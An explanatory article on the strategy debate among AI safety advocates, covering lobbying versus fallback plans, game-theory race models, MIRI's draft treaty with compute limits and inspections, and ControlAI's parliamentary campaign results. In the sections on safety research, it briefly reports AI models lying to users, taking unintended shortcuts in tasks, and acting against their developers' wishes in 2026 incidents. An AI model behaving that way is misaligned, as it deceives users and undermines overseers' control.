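# Government regulation or fallback plans: the strategy dispute among AI safety advocates

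## The advocates and the choice they face

AI safety advocates are people and organisations who try to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Since 2023 many of them have put most of their effort into influencing governments by briefing legislators, drafting treaties and organising voters. Advocates disagree about how much of a small movement's money and time should go to this work, and about what to do if governments refuse or act too late.

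The advocates' greatest fear is that humans will lose control of AI. The campaign group ControlAI, in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, describes AI companies as racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The advocates say nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on the problem, wrote in its 2024 strategy update that rushing ahead would very likely cause human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, about one chance in ten over a century, is far lower but still enormous. Timing matters as much as the odds, and when MIRI polled its researchers in autumn 2023, their median guess was that AI with a roughly human range of abilities was nine years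 away.

Some advocates therefore want a pause in the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, usually through an international agreement. PauseAI, a volunteer organisation that campaigns for a pause, says in its *Theory of Change* that it should last "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". PauseAI argues that the pause must be international because any company or country that stops alone loses money and power to those that continue. It sees two routes. Governments could sign a treaty, as they did against blinding laser weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or one company in the chip supply chain could stop its work, since Nvidia designs nearly all the chips for large training runs, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. Google designs its own chips, so Nvidia is a weaker choke point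 than PauseAI suggests, but TSMC makes Google's chips too. Few of these advocates oppose AI itself. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, but MIRI also holds that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy.

### From research to politics

Until about 2022, the movement put most of its effort into technical research and good relations with the AI companies. MIRI is an extreme case. Yudkowsky and two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It focused on research or on building up the research community for most of two decades, until one of its leaders, Nate Soares, wrote in December 2020 that the latest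 research push had "largely failed".

In 2022, Scott Alexander, a writer close to the movement, explained on his blog Astral Codex Ten why hardly anyone was trying to slow AI down. Readers kept asking him why people who thought AI might end the world did not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. Part of his answer was that people worried about safety had started the companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. The press introduced OpenAI as Elon Musk's attempt to stop AI from destroying the world, and a group of its safety researchers later left to found Anthropic as a more careful alternative. DeepMind and OpenAI employed two of the world's largest AI safety teams.

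Alexander called the argument for a break with the companies "pretty slim". He argued that a campaign of shame would do most harm to the companies most responsive to it, and would pass the lead to firms such as Facebook that cared less. American regulation would not bind China. Using dates he admitted were invented, he described the choice as one between superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044, or from China in 2048. If the movement became openly hostile, it would also lose its funding inside the companies, its access to the newest models and the goodwill of ordinary AI researchers, who might come to see it as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might agree to stopgaps such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results.

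Two of Alexander's own remarks are hard to reconcile with that verdict. He granted that the founding of OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind, which friendly relations were supposed to prevent. And when he told policy specialists that an agreement with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than alignment, and he conceded the point. (When he asked the same specialists what their plan was, they tended to reply that somebody else was working on it.) Alexander's essay is good evidence of what insiders believed in 2022, but weak evidence that slowing AI would have failed, since almost nobody had tried.

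In December, three weeks after ChatGPT's public release, a researcher at the AI Impacts project argued for trying to slow AI development. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) observed that people who feared AI could end the world kept proposing to build a safer AI first, and that preventing anyone from building the dangerous kind deserved at least some thought.

Government action then began to look possible for the first time. In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That autumn MIRI's chief executive attended a US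 Senate forum, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. In November the British government gathered ministers and company heads at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. ControlAI had drawn up policy recommendations for the summit, according to its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025).

MIRI moved furthest towards policy. During 2023 it began to prioritise policy and communications over research, because it had lost hope in a technical solution and become slightly more hopeful about politicians. One of its researchers dissented in the announcement. This researcher expected more from influencing decision-makers at the companies and building a scientific consensus than from "substantial regulatory success" within one to three years. The researcher also wanted MIRI to work on technical questions that regulators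 would need answered, such as what to measure in a safety standard. The dispute over strategy therefore existed within MIRI, the most pessimistic organisation in the field, when the turn to politics began.

The early enthusiasm in Washington did not last. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, judged that technology companies, perhaps surprised at first by lawmakers' sudden interest, had since pulled ahead of the advocates of regulation. By October 2026 the balance had shifted again. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that committees funding candidates who favour AI safety had become major funders in the US midterm elections, while the best-known committee against regulation had received no new donations in a quarter. They attributed the shift partly to a series of incidents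 in which AI systems had acted against their developers' wishes.

### Who does what

ControlAI plans to write policies aimed at superintelligence, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including members of parliament, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a public position. The policies would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit certain precursors such as AI that automates AI research, create a licensing system, and require companies to show before running a system that it will not use forbidden capabilities. ControlAI wants individual countries to adopt such laws first and then build towards a treaty. ControlAI (2026) reported that its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026.

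MIRI supplies research and treaty proposals. Its charitable status limits how much it can campaign, so it works with organisations that can campaign more freely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda by MIRI's technical governance team, compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The team favours one in which states first build what it calls an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI across borders, and later use it to coordinate a halt.

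PauseAI organises the public. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Its volunteers write to politicians, meet them and hold demonstrations. They aim to build a constituency, which in this debate means an organised group of voters whom politicians can see, count and expect to remember an issue at an election. The organisation is small. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it has spent under $600,000 in total since 2023, across more than 15 countries.

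PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI, though people often confuse the two because of their similar names. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, started it after the March 2023 letter. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she describes a mix of public education, lobbying and grassroots organising for a treaty. PauseAI used to present PauseAI US as one of the national organisations in its network, but in 2026 PauseAI's leaders told supporters by email that they no longer endorsed its leadership. A recipient posted the email on LessWrong, a forum where much of the movement argues. The discussion there, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, was mainly about how to treat people who work for AI companies. PauseAI's leaders wanted to criticise harmful actions without judging people's character. Elmore had written, "It’s wrong to work for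 the AI companies and it’s wrong to defend them." Several commenters disliked her manner but still thought PauseAI's principle was mistaken, because people have to judge character to know whom to trust.

Stop AI practises civil disobedience. Goldman reported that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched it in 2024 after Elmore expelled them from her group for wanting to break the law. Its members have focused on OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

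Policy institutes are among the more moderate advocates. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, recommend measures that would let frontier development continue: more AI expertise in government, better ways of measuring what systems can do, independent auditors, public records of incidents, disclosure by developers and clear liability for harm. They chose these measures because people worried about present harms, such as surveillance or working conditions, could support them as readily as people worried about extinction.

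Safety researchers who work inside AI companies, or closely with them, test models for dangerous behaviour and look for ways to align them. Many regard this as the most useful thing a worried person can do. Campaigners are divided about them. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion said both sides could gain if safety researchers published findings and PauseAI took them to politicians as evidence for a halt, but feared that threats to put company employees on trial would end this cooperation. Hashim and Irwin also name an AI company, Anthropic, as a backer of Public First, one of the committees that fund safety-minded candidates.

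How these groups fit together is a matter of opinion. Da Rui and Fournes use a scheme from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer, who held that a durable movement needs four roles filled at once. Citizens make concern look normal, reformers work within institutions, change agents organise the public, and rebels force an issue onto the agenda through defiance. Da Rui and Fournes class ControlAI and MIRI as reformers and PauseAI as a change agent that uses protests to show how many people care. They concede that Moyer's scheme is a practitioner's rule of thumb. They were also asking for donations, and under the scheme their own organisation fills a role that the movement would otherwise lack.

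### Policy first, fallbacks and hedges

Three terms recur in the argument over strategy. A policy-first strategy puts most of a movement's effort into binding government rules or treaties, because its supporters think other measures are not enough without them. A fallback plan is a course of action that advocates prepare in case governments do not adopt the preferred policy in time. A hedge is work they do now, alongside the main plan, that pays off whether or not that plan succeeds.

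Suppose the residents of a riverside street want the council to build a flood wall. They follow a policy-first strategy, spending nearly every free evening on petitions and council meetings, because no household can hold back a river by itself. They also agree on a fallback plan, to be used only if the autumn rains arrive before the wall is built, which sets out which neighbours will move to whose upper floor and who will drive the van. On Saturdays some of them clear the storm drains as a hedge, since clear drains help with or without the wall.

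MIRI's Off Switch looks like a fallback, because MIRI proposed it as the best objective if politicians lack the will for a moratorium. But only governments can build it, so it doesn't help if they do nothing. PauseAI US claims something close to a hedge. On its donation page, *PauseAI US*, the group tells donors that it can do good without winning a treaty, and that most of its benefit will probably come from making moderate measures easier to pass. That covers the failure of one policy, but it still assumes that another succeeds. Alignment research seems to be a full hedge, but MIRI, which still funds some, doubts that it will succeed unless policy first gives researchers more time. Whether an activity counts as a hedge therefore depends on what one believes about the problem.

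The dispute is about how much to stake on government and what to prepare in case governments do not act. Alexander's contemporaries staked very little on government, ControlAI stakes nearly everything, and MIRI's dissenting researcher wanted a mixture. Answering the first question does not settle the second, since the residents by the river can spend all but one of their evenings on the council and use the remaining one to plan the evacuation. MIRI has a particular reason to consider the second question, because it expects its own policy work to fail and pursues it only because every other plan it knows of looks worse.

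Both questions are about scarce resources. Gates (2026), a former full-time organiser, surveyed the volunteer groups in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* and argued that the time left for slowing AI is probably short and that these groups have received far less money than the rest of the field. When da Rui and Fournes made their appeal in 2026, PauseAI had enough money to last until October of that year. For an organisation in that position, work on any fallback plan takes staff time away from the campaign.

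## The argument that only governments can stop the race

The case for a policy-first strategy is scattered across the advocates' writing. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Competition keeps any single company or country from stopping alone.
2. Technical safety work will not be ready in time.
3. Governments could agree on a binding halt and check that everyone keeps to it.
4. Governments that understood the danger would slow AI development instead of racing.

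If all four hold, only governments can stop the race, and a small movement should spend most of its money and time on moving them. (That last step also assumes that campaigners can persuade politicians, which depends on the record of lobbying and organising.)

### Why nobody stops alone

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins and keeps control of its system scores 100 points. In the harshest version of the model, the loser scores nothing. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which harms both states equally. The authors took that figure from surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge that such estimates are uncertain. Two of the seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, and the paper has not yet been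 peer reviewed.

The table applies the paper's formula to A, one of two equally capable states. If both race or both pause, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82 per cent of the time.

| | Losing control costs 100 | The same, with a treaty penalty of 25 for racing | Losing control costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A races, B pauses | 57 | 32 | 20 |
| A pauses, B races | 6 | 6 | −31 |
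| Both race | 28 | 3 | −18 |

The 57 is A's 82 per cent chance of winning multiplied by the 70 points that an average win is worth (85 for the safe outcomes minus 15 for the disasters).

When losing control is counted as a loss of 100 and there is no treaty, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gives A 57 rather than 50 if B pauses, and 28 rather than 6 if B races. B faces the same payoffs. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 28 each, although they would have got 50 each by pausing together.

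An enforceable treaty, which the published model does not include, changes the choice. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheats and other countries then impose sanctions worth 50 points, so a state that races loses 25 points on average. Pausing is then better whatever the rival does. A penalty of 5 points would change nothing, and at 15 points a state would pause only if it trusted its rival to pause too.

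If leaders value the harm from losing control at 400, A prefers to pause when B pauses and to race when B races, even without a penalty. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. They also doubt that promises and penalties can change the payoffs much when a state believes its survival is at stake. If they are right, a treaty would have to work mainly by reassuring each side that the other will pause. With these numbers, A should pause once it thinks B is about 30 per cent likely to do the same, so the reassurance need not be complete.

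All these scores depend heavily on the assumptions. Doubling the assumed uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence roughly halves the cost at which pausing together becomes stable. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would raise that cost.

The best objection to this premise is that rivals sometimes restrain themselves without government intervention. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined when profit-seeking firms would do this. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a slower, fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms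 risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when the risk is low, but racing together is no longer stable when the risk is high. The leader then stops at a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and waits, while a firm that has fallen behind hurries to catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

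Advocates can reply using the same model, because its firms care only about lost profits. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms race, and safety work moves at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety work would give up 5 percentage points of growth. Two firms that start level with safety work would both earn more by racing unless the risk of disaster exceeded about 5 per cent a year. A steady risk just below that level amounts to a nearly 40 per cent chance of disaster over a decade. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide how capable their unreleased systems are, since a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Unlike a competitor, a government could require firms to disclose those capabilities.

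There is less room for restraint between countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. Voluntary restraint is therefore possible, but only if firms are very frightened and can see what their rivals are doing.

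### Whether safety research can catch up

MIRI turned to policy in 2023 because of its judgements about alignment research and the public. It wrote that the field had made little progress relative to what alignment would probably require, and that most researchers were not working on the core difficulties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and those staff took this as a sign that dangerous systems might need few or no further discoveries. Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for a shutdown of AI development was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and MIRI found the public's reactions surprisingly reasonable. It began explaining its views to a wide audience, mainly to advance its policy goal.

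Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than some of their colleagues. They think people should not attempt alignment until human intelligence has been enhanced. On that view, a halt has to last as long as the enhancement takes, and research by today's scientists does little to shorten it.

Other researchers think the technical problem may have a solution with a low alignment tax, meaning the extra resources needed to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. If the tax is low enough, developers will adopt the solution voluntarily, without a treaty. One proposal relies on the working grasp that language models already have of what people mean. Developers would state an agent's goals in ordinary language and have separate copies of the model review its plans before it acts. Another proposal is to train a system until it understands people fairly well but could not yet escape, and then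 to tie its goals to its own concept of human flourishing. Supporters concede that nobody knows whether such goals would stay the same in a system that keeps learning and modifying itself.

A commenter beneath MIRI's announcement objected to its pessimism on different grounds. The commenter counted only ten or twenty people who had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment, many of whom shared the same background assumptions, and compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a wrong assumption, until Einstein suddenly removed the difficulty. The commenter concluded that the lack of progress so far is weak evidence about the next ten years. Another commenter, who spoke for MIRI, was comfortable assuming that nobody would solve alignment in time, but admitted that without this premise "I'd indeed be much less gung-ho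 about government intervention."

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the pessimists, though less decisively than they suggest. Scher and colleagues pointed out in November 2025 that users could still easily trick leading models into producing forbidden output. Models also lied to users and found unintended shortcuts in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent this. The incidents of 2026, in which AI systems acted against their developers' wishes, also support the pessimists' view. Amodei's appeal does too, since the head of an AI company has commercial reasons to say that his safety work is keeping up. This evidence shows that current methods do not produce reliable systems. But it doesn't show that the cheap proposals would fail, because a supporter can answer that companies have not applied them properly.

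AI companies instead propose having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones are more dangerous to rely on if they are misaligned. They also note that OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to automate alignment research, and that no company has published a detailed plan.

MIRI grants that automated research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but says that relying on it would be an irresponsible gamble. This is a weaker premise than "alignment will not be ready", and much easier to defend. But it makes the harm from waiting matter more. If advanced AI would cure diseases, a halt of several decades means that many people now alive will die without those cures. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten and cares mostly about people living today could support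 a pause of a year or two and still reject the much longer halt MIRI wants.

### How governments would enforce a halt

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty to show what enforcement would look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an Executive Council where each could veto decisions. A technical body would carry out the daily work. Other countries would gain access to AI chips by joining, and would face export controls and perhaps sanctions if they stayed out.

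AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms, so the draft treaty restricts both. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps. The treaty would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain one with more than 10²³ FLOP.

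To enforce the limits, governments would have to bring every large group of AI chips into registered, monitored sites within 120 days. A group counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so anyone cheating with an unregistered cluster would make slow progress. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) guessed that only about three factories in the world make the main component.

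The ban on research is the most contentious part. The authors think they need it because better algorithms keep reducing the computation required for a given level of ability, each year to a third of the previous year's level, according to the estimate they use. If that went on for a little over four years, the requirement would fall a hundredfold, and 16 chips could do in a week what now takes them two years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, and the authors dislike that idea and doubt it is possible. They would therefore prohibit work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, while allowing research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

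American law may not permit such a ban. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech. Scher said the question is still open. He defends the treaty more generally by arguing that governments have done similar things before. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency runs about 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, and American and Soviet inspectors spent years checking each other's missile plants. He did not claim that these precedents make an AI treaty normal or easy.

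The paper acknowledges that inspectors might miss some chips and research. Intelligence agencies can find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its size and power use, and probably one with 10,000. Detection is uncertain at 1,000 chips, and the paper predicts that it would become very hard below 100. Each government might also hold back some chips and a few leading scientists for a secret project while the monitoring system was being set up. Large research efforts would be difficult to hide, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But a handful of people exploring a new approach on ordinary hardware might escape notice. Chips secure enough to report on their own use are probably two to five years away.

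The draft has another weakness, which it does not address. A surprise inspection of a suspected site requires a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China. As written, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still learn about the other's work from spies, satellites and whistleblowers, but the two countries most able to build superintelligence would be the best protected from inspection.

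Delay makes enforcement harder. It is easier to check that nobody is training a large new model than to check what people are doing with an existing one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this limitation was acceptable because existing models did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. AI has become considerably more capable since then. Once models can do the research, inspectors also have to monitor how people use them, and can learn little about how much research is under way by counting scientists.

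The paper concludes that its proposed treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at once, but that the political will for it did not exist. It proposes starting with modest steps such as exchanging information. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the argument's premise. Governments could probably detect and stop the largest training runs, which would slow AI down. It is much less certain that they could stop all progress towards superintelligence for decades.

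### What alarmed governments would do

Scher and colleagues believe that world leaders would find the political will to act if they understood the risk. They offer little evidence for this, though the rest of the strategy depends on it. Even PauseAI concedes that well-informed politicians might not want to slow AI in their own country, because of AI's economic and strategic value.

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), an essay in the magazine Palladium, gives the most hostile account of what would happen instead. Landau-Taylor predicts that if campaigners convince Washington that AI holds the key to humanity's future and is too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government will do what it has done with every powerful new technology for a century and develop it for military purposes. The same researchers would carry on the same work in military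 laboratories.

His main evidence is what happened when the movement tried to alarm technologists. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met its founder at an event run by the organisation that became MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. A charity close to the movement gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Landau-Taylor says he asked two of the movement's leaders in 2013 whether their warnings might speed up AI. Both thought it quite possible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

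This history shows that people who hear AI is immensely powerful may decide to build it. But Scher gives several cases in which governments held back. Countries banned biological weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in 2014 the United States stopped funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Landau-Taylor's "every" is therefore too strong, but the exceptions are not very comforting. Scher notes that the ozone-destroying chemicals had a market of around $10 billion, while investors valued Nvidia alone at $4 trillion in 2025. (The comparison is rough, because one figure is a market and the other a share value.) Nuclear weapons offered a large military advantage, as AI does, and the superpowers built enormous arsenals before negotiating limits. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, governments that built it first would not survive to negotiate.

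The advocates' best reply is that a nuclear arsenal does not turn on its owner, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people who built it along with everyone else. A leader who believes that has no reason to want to be first. Everything then depends on which belief the campaign spreads, and the model of Roussel and colleagues gives a way to see this. Let W be the advantage of winning the race, from 0 for none to 1 for everything, and let C be the cost of losing control, in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two equal states, under the assumptions behind the table, pausing together is stable when

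C ≥ 2.6W − 1.

C must reach about 1.6 if the winner takes everything, but 0.8 is enough if W is 0.7. Warnings about loss of control make a pause more likely by raising C in leaders' minds, while talk of AI as the key to world power makes one less likely by raising W. Most campaign material raises both, since an AI that could destroy humanity sounds like one that could win a war. Landau-Taylor in effect predicts that governments will hear only the part about power.

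He also denies that delay would help, whoever imposed it. He thinks American institutions are declining, so a government facing superintelligence in ten years would handle it worse than today's would. He sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and thinks worried people should work on making institutions more competent. Scher and colleagues would use the extra time for alignment research, and would lift the restrictions once researchers had built up years of demonstrated success and agreed on methods that work, among other conditions. Meeting those conditions depends more on scientists than on the quality of government, but governments would have to maintain the halt in the meantime, and Landau-Taylor's doubts about their competence carry weight there.

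#### Laws that outlive their purpose

Even if a government passed laws to slow AI, others could later use them for different ends. Critics of AI regulation point to the American environmental movement of the 1970s, one of the most successful campaigns in the country's history. It won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The critics say this process now delays wind farms, solar plants and railways that would cut carbon emissions, while oil drilling and highways have obtained exemptions. They expect AI licensing to work similarly, with exemptions for large companies and the armed forces. Governments followed a similar pattern with nuclear technology, tightly restricting civilian reactors while building thousands of bombs. Fudenberg and Koh mention a related worry among critics, that government intervention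 would mainly protect the profits of the leading AI companies.

Advocates answer that they know regulation often goes wrong, but that it should be compared with an unregulated race, which they expect to end far worse. They also favour narrow rules. A fixed limit on computing power leaves less room for lobbying than a permit system in which officials judge every project on its merits. Yet the MIRI treaty also leaves room for exceptions. Its technical body could authorise larger runs for uses it considers safe and apply lighter checks at sensitive sites. MIRI notes that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, but insists that inspectors would still have to rule out dangerous work there. A military exemption would nonetheless be the most natural one for a government to demand, and it would leave open the route that Landau-Taylor fears.

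If a government locates the country's AI chips and gathers them into registered sites to enforce a halt, a later president could use them for a national project to join the race. Scher and colleagues would leave the chips in private hands and cap production, and they point out that other countries could more easily disable chips concentrated in a few known places. They accept that the treaty might still break down, since leaders who suspected a secret project abroad might leave it and build superintelligence themselves.

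#### Handing the lead to a rival

The objection politicians raise most readily is about China. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, as saying an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose head had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

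The advocates' own analysis largely agrees about a pause by one country alone. Under the same assumptions as in the table, a leading state that would win 90 per cent of the time if both sides raced should pause, even against a racing rival, once losing control is about as bad as winning is good. The rival should keep racing until losing control is nearly four times as bad as winning is good. Between those values, the leader pauses while the rival keeps racing, and the rival's chance of winning rises from 10 to 33 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion.

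MIRI and PauseAI reply that this is why they want an international pause and do not expect a national one to be enough. The objection is stronger against ControlAI's plan to start with national laws. A country such as Britain gives up little by going first because it has no commanding lead. The order matters much more for the United States, but it could avoid most of the problem by passing a law that takes effect only when China adopts a matching one.

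Government action so far fits neither the advocates' hopes nor Landau-Taylor's prediction. Roussel and colleagues see growing concern in the official response since 2023, which included an American order that developers share safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park and an international network of safety institutes. These measures gave governments more information about AI but did not limit the size of training runs.

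In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was due to meet by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The two governments had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Bessent stressed that the countries would go on competing. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

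Advocates can fairly say that these leaders are not yet alarmed enough to test the premise. The talks show that rivals can discuss the danger while they compete, and a warning channel gives them a little of the reassurance they need in a trust dilemma. But moderate alarm has made the two governments more careful about accidents without slowing either down.

### What the conclusion needs

The policy-first conclusion can hold even if most of its premises are weakened. Advocates need to show only that nobody should count on companies to restrain themselves, not that companies never could. They can also admit that alignment research might succeed in time, if the chance of failure is large enough to justify what is lost by waiting. An imperfectly enforced halt would still be worthwhile if it delayed the most dangerous systems by several years and researchers used those years well, but inspectors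 must at least be able to find the largest training runs.

The claim that alarmed governments would slow down has no such weaker version. If alarm mostly drives governments to race, a successful campaign to persuade them does more harm than a failed one. This premise also has the least evidence of the four, because no government has yet been frightened enough of superintelligence to show how it would respond. Advocates can influence that response through what they tell politicians, because fear of losing control of AI gives leaders a reason to stop that fear of losing the race does not.

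## Persuading lawmakers or organising voters

Supporters of relying on governments assume that a small movement can get them to act, but disagree about what has held politicians back so far. ControlAI thinks most politicians have never had the danger explained to them. PauseAI thinks many understand it well enough but have nothing to gain by acting, because no organised voters would reward them. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, an early 2025 essay, Anton Leicht blames a lack of political leverage and the absence of a party willing to adopt the cause. A donor who agrees with ControlAI will pay for briefings, while one who agrees with PauseAI will pay for local organisers. A donor who agrees with Leicht may want the movement to change its demands before it spends anything more.

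### Briefing lawmakers one by one

Gabriel Alfour, who originated ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, believes that most politicians have not heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He says other policy groups assumed that politicians would find these topics too extreme, and kept to milder ones.

ControlAI first wrote a general proposal called *A Narrow Path*, then policy briefs for individual countries and draft bills for Britain and the United States, so that a politician who agrees has something definite to support. Its staff then write to lawmakers they have never met and ask for a meeting, where they explain the risk of extinction openly and ask the lawmaker to sign a public statement. They encourage those who sign to speak about the subject in public and then to act in parliament, such as by calling a debate or proposing an amendment. ControlAI invites any citizen or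 organisation to copy the method.

Britain was the first test, and in May 2026 two members of Torchbearer Community, one of them writing as lgonza, published an evaluation of the campaign there. They disclosed a conflict of interest. Torchbearer collaborates with ControlAI, and some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer and belong to it. ControlAI also commented on the draft and supplied much of the data.

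The campaign began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Sixteen months later, 125 politicians had signed the statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did the parliamentary work and held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians they met who had not already backed the campaign, about 48.5 per cent signed, compared with just over a third in the first three months.

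Politicians who accept a meeting about AI and extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email, so the result is no reason to expect half of Parliament to sign. But it is good evidence for part of Alfour's diagnosis. When the campaign started, the evaluators could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. Well over a hundred British politicians signed one when they were asked.

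The statement they signed is milder than ControlAI's own demands. It mentions the risk of extinction and includes the sentence "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It then calls on Britain to deliver the binding regulation its government had already promised for the most powerful systems. It does not call for a licensing system or a ban on superintelligence, so an MP could sign it in good conscience and later vote against most of ControlAI's programme.

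### From signatures to laws

Lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, most of them about climate or the environment, and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest. That ranking depends on who is counted, because ControlAI's total includes members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures, while some of the other campaigns recruited only MPs. The evaluators say that ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two houses, which implies about 46 MPs. The table compares that number with the figures for three of the other campaigns.

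| Campaign | What MPs signed up to | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Statement on extinction risk and binding AI regulation | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | Support for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5½ years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on membership of the European Union | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (2005) | A parliamentary motion for a binding climate law | 412 | 3½ years | about 118 |

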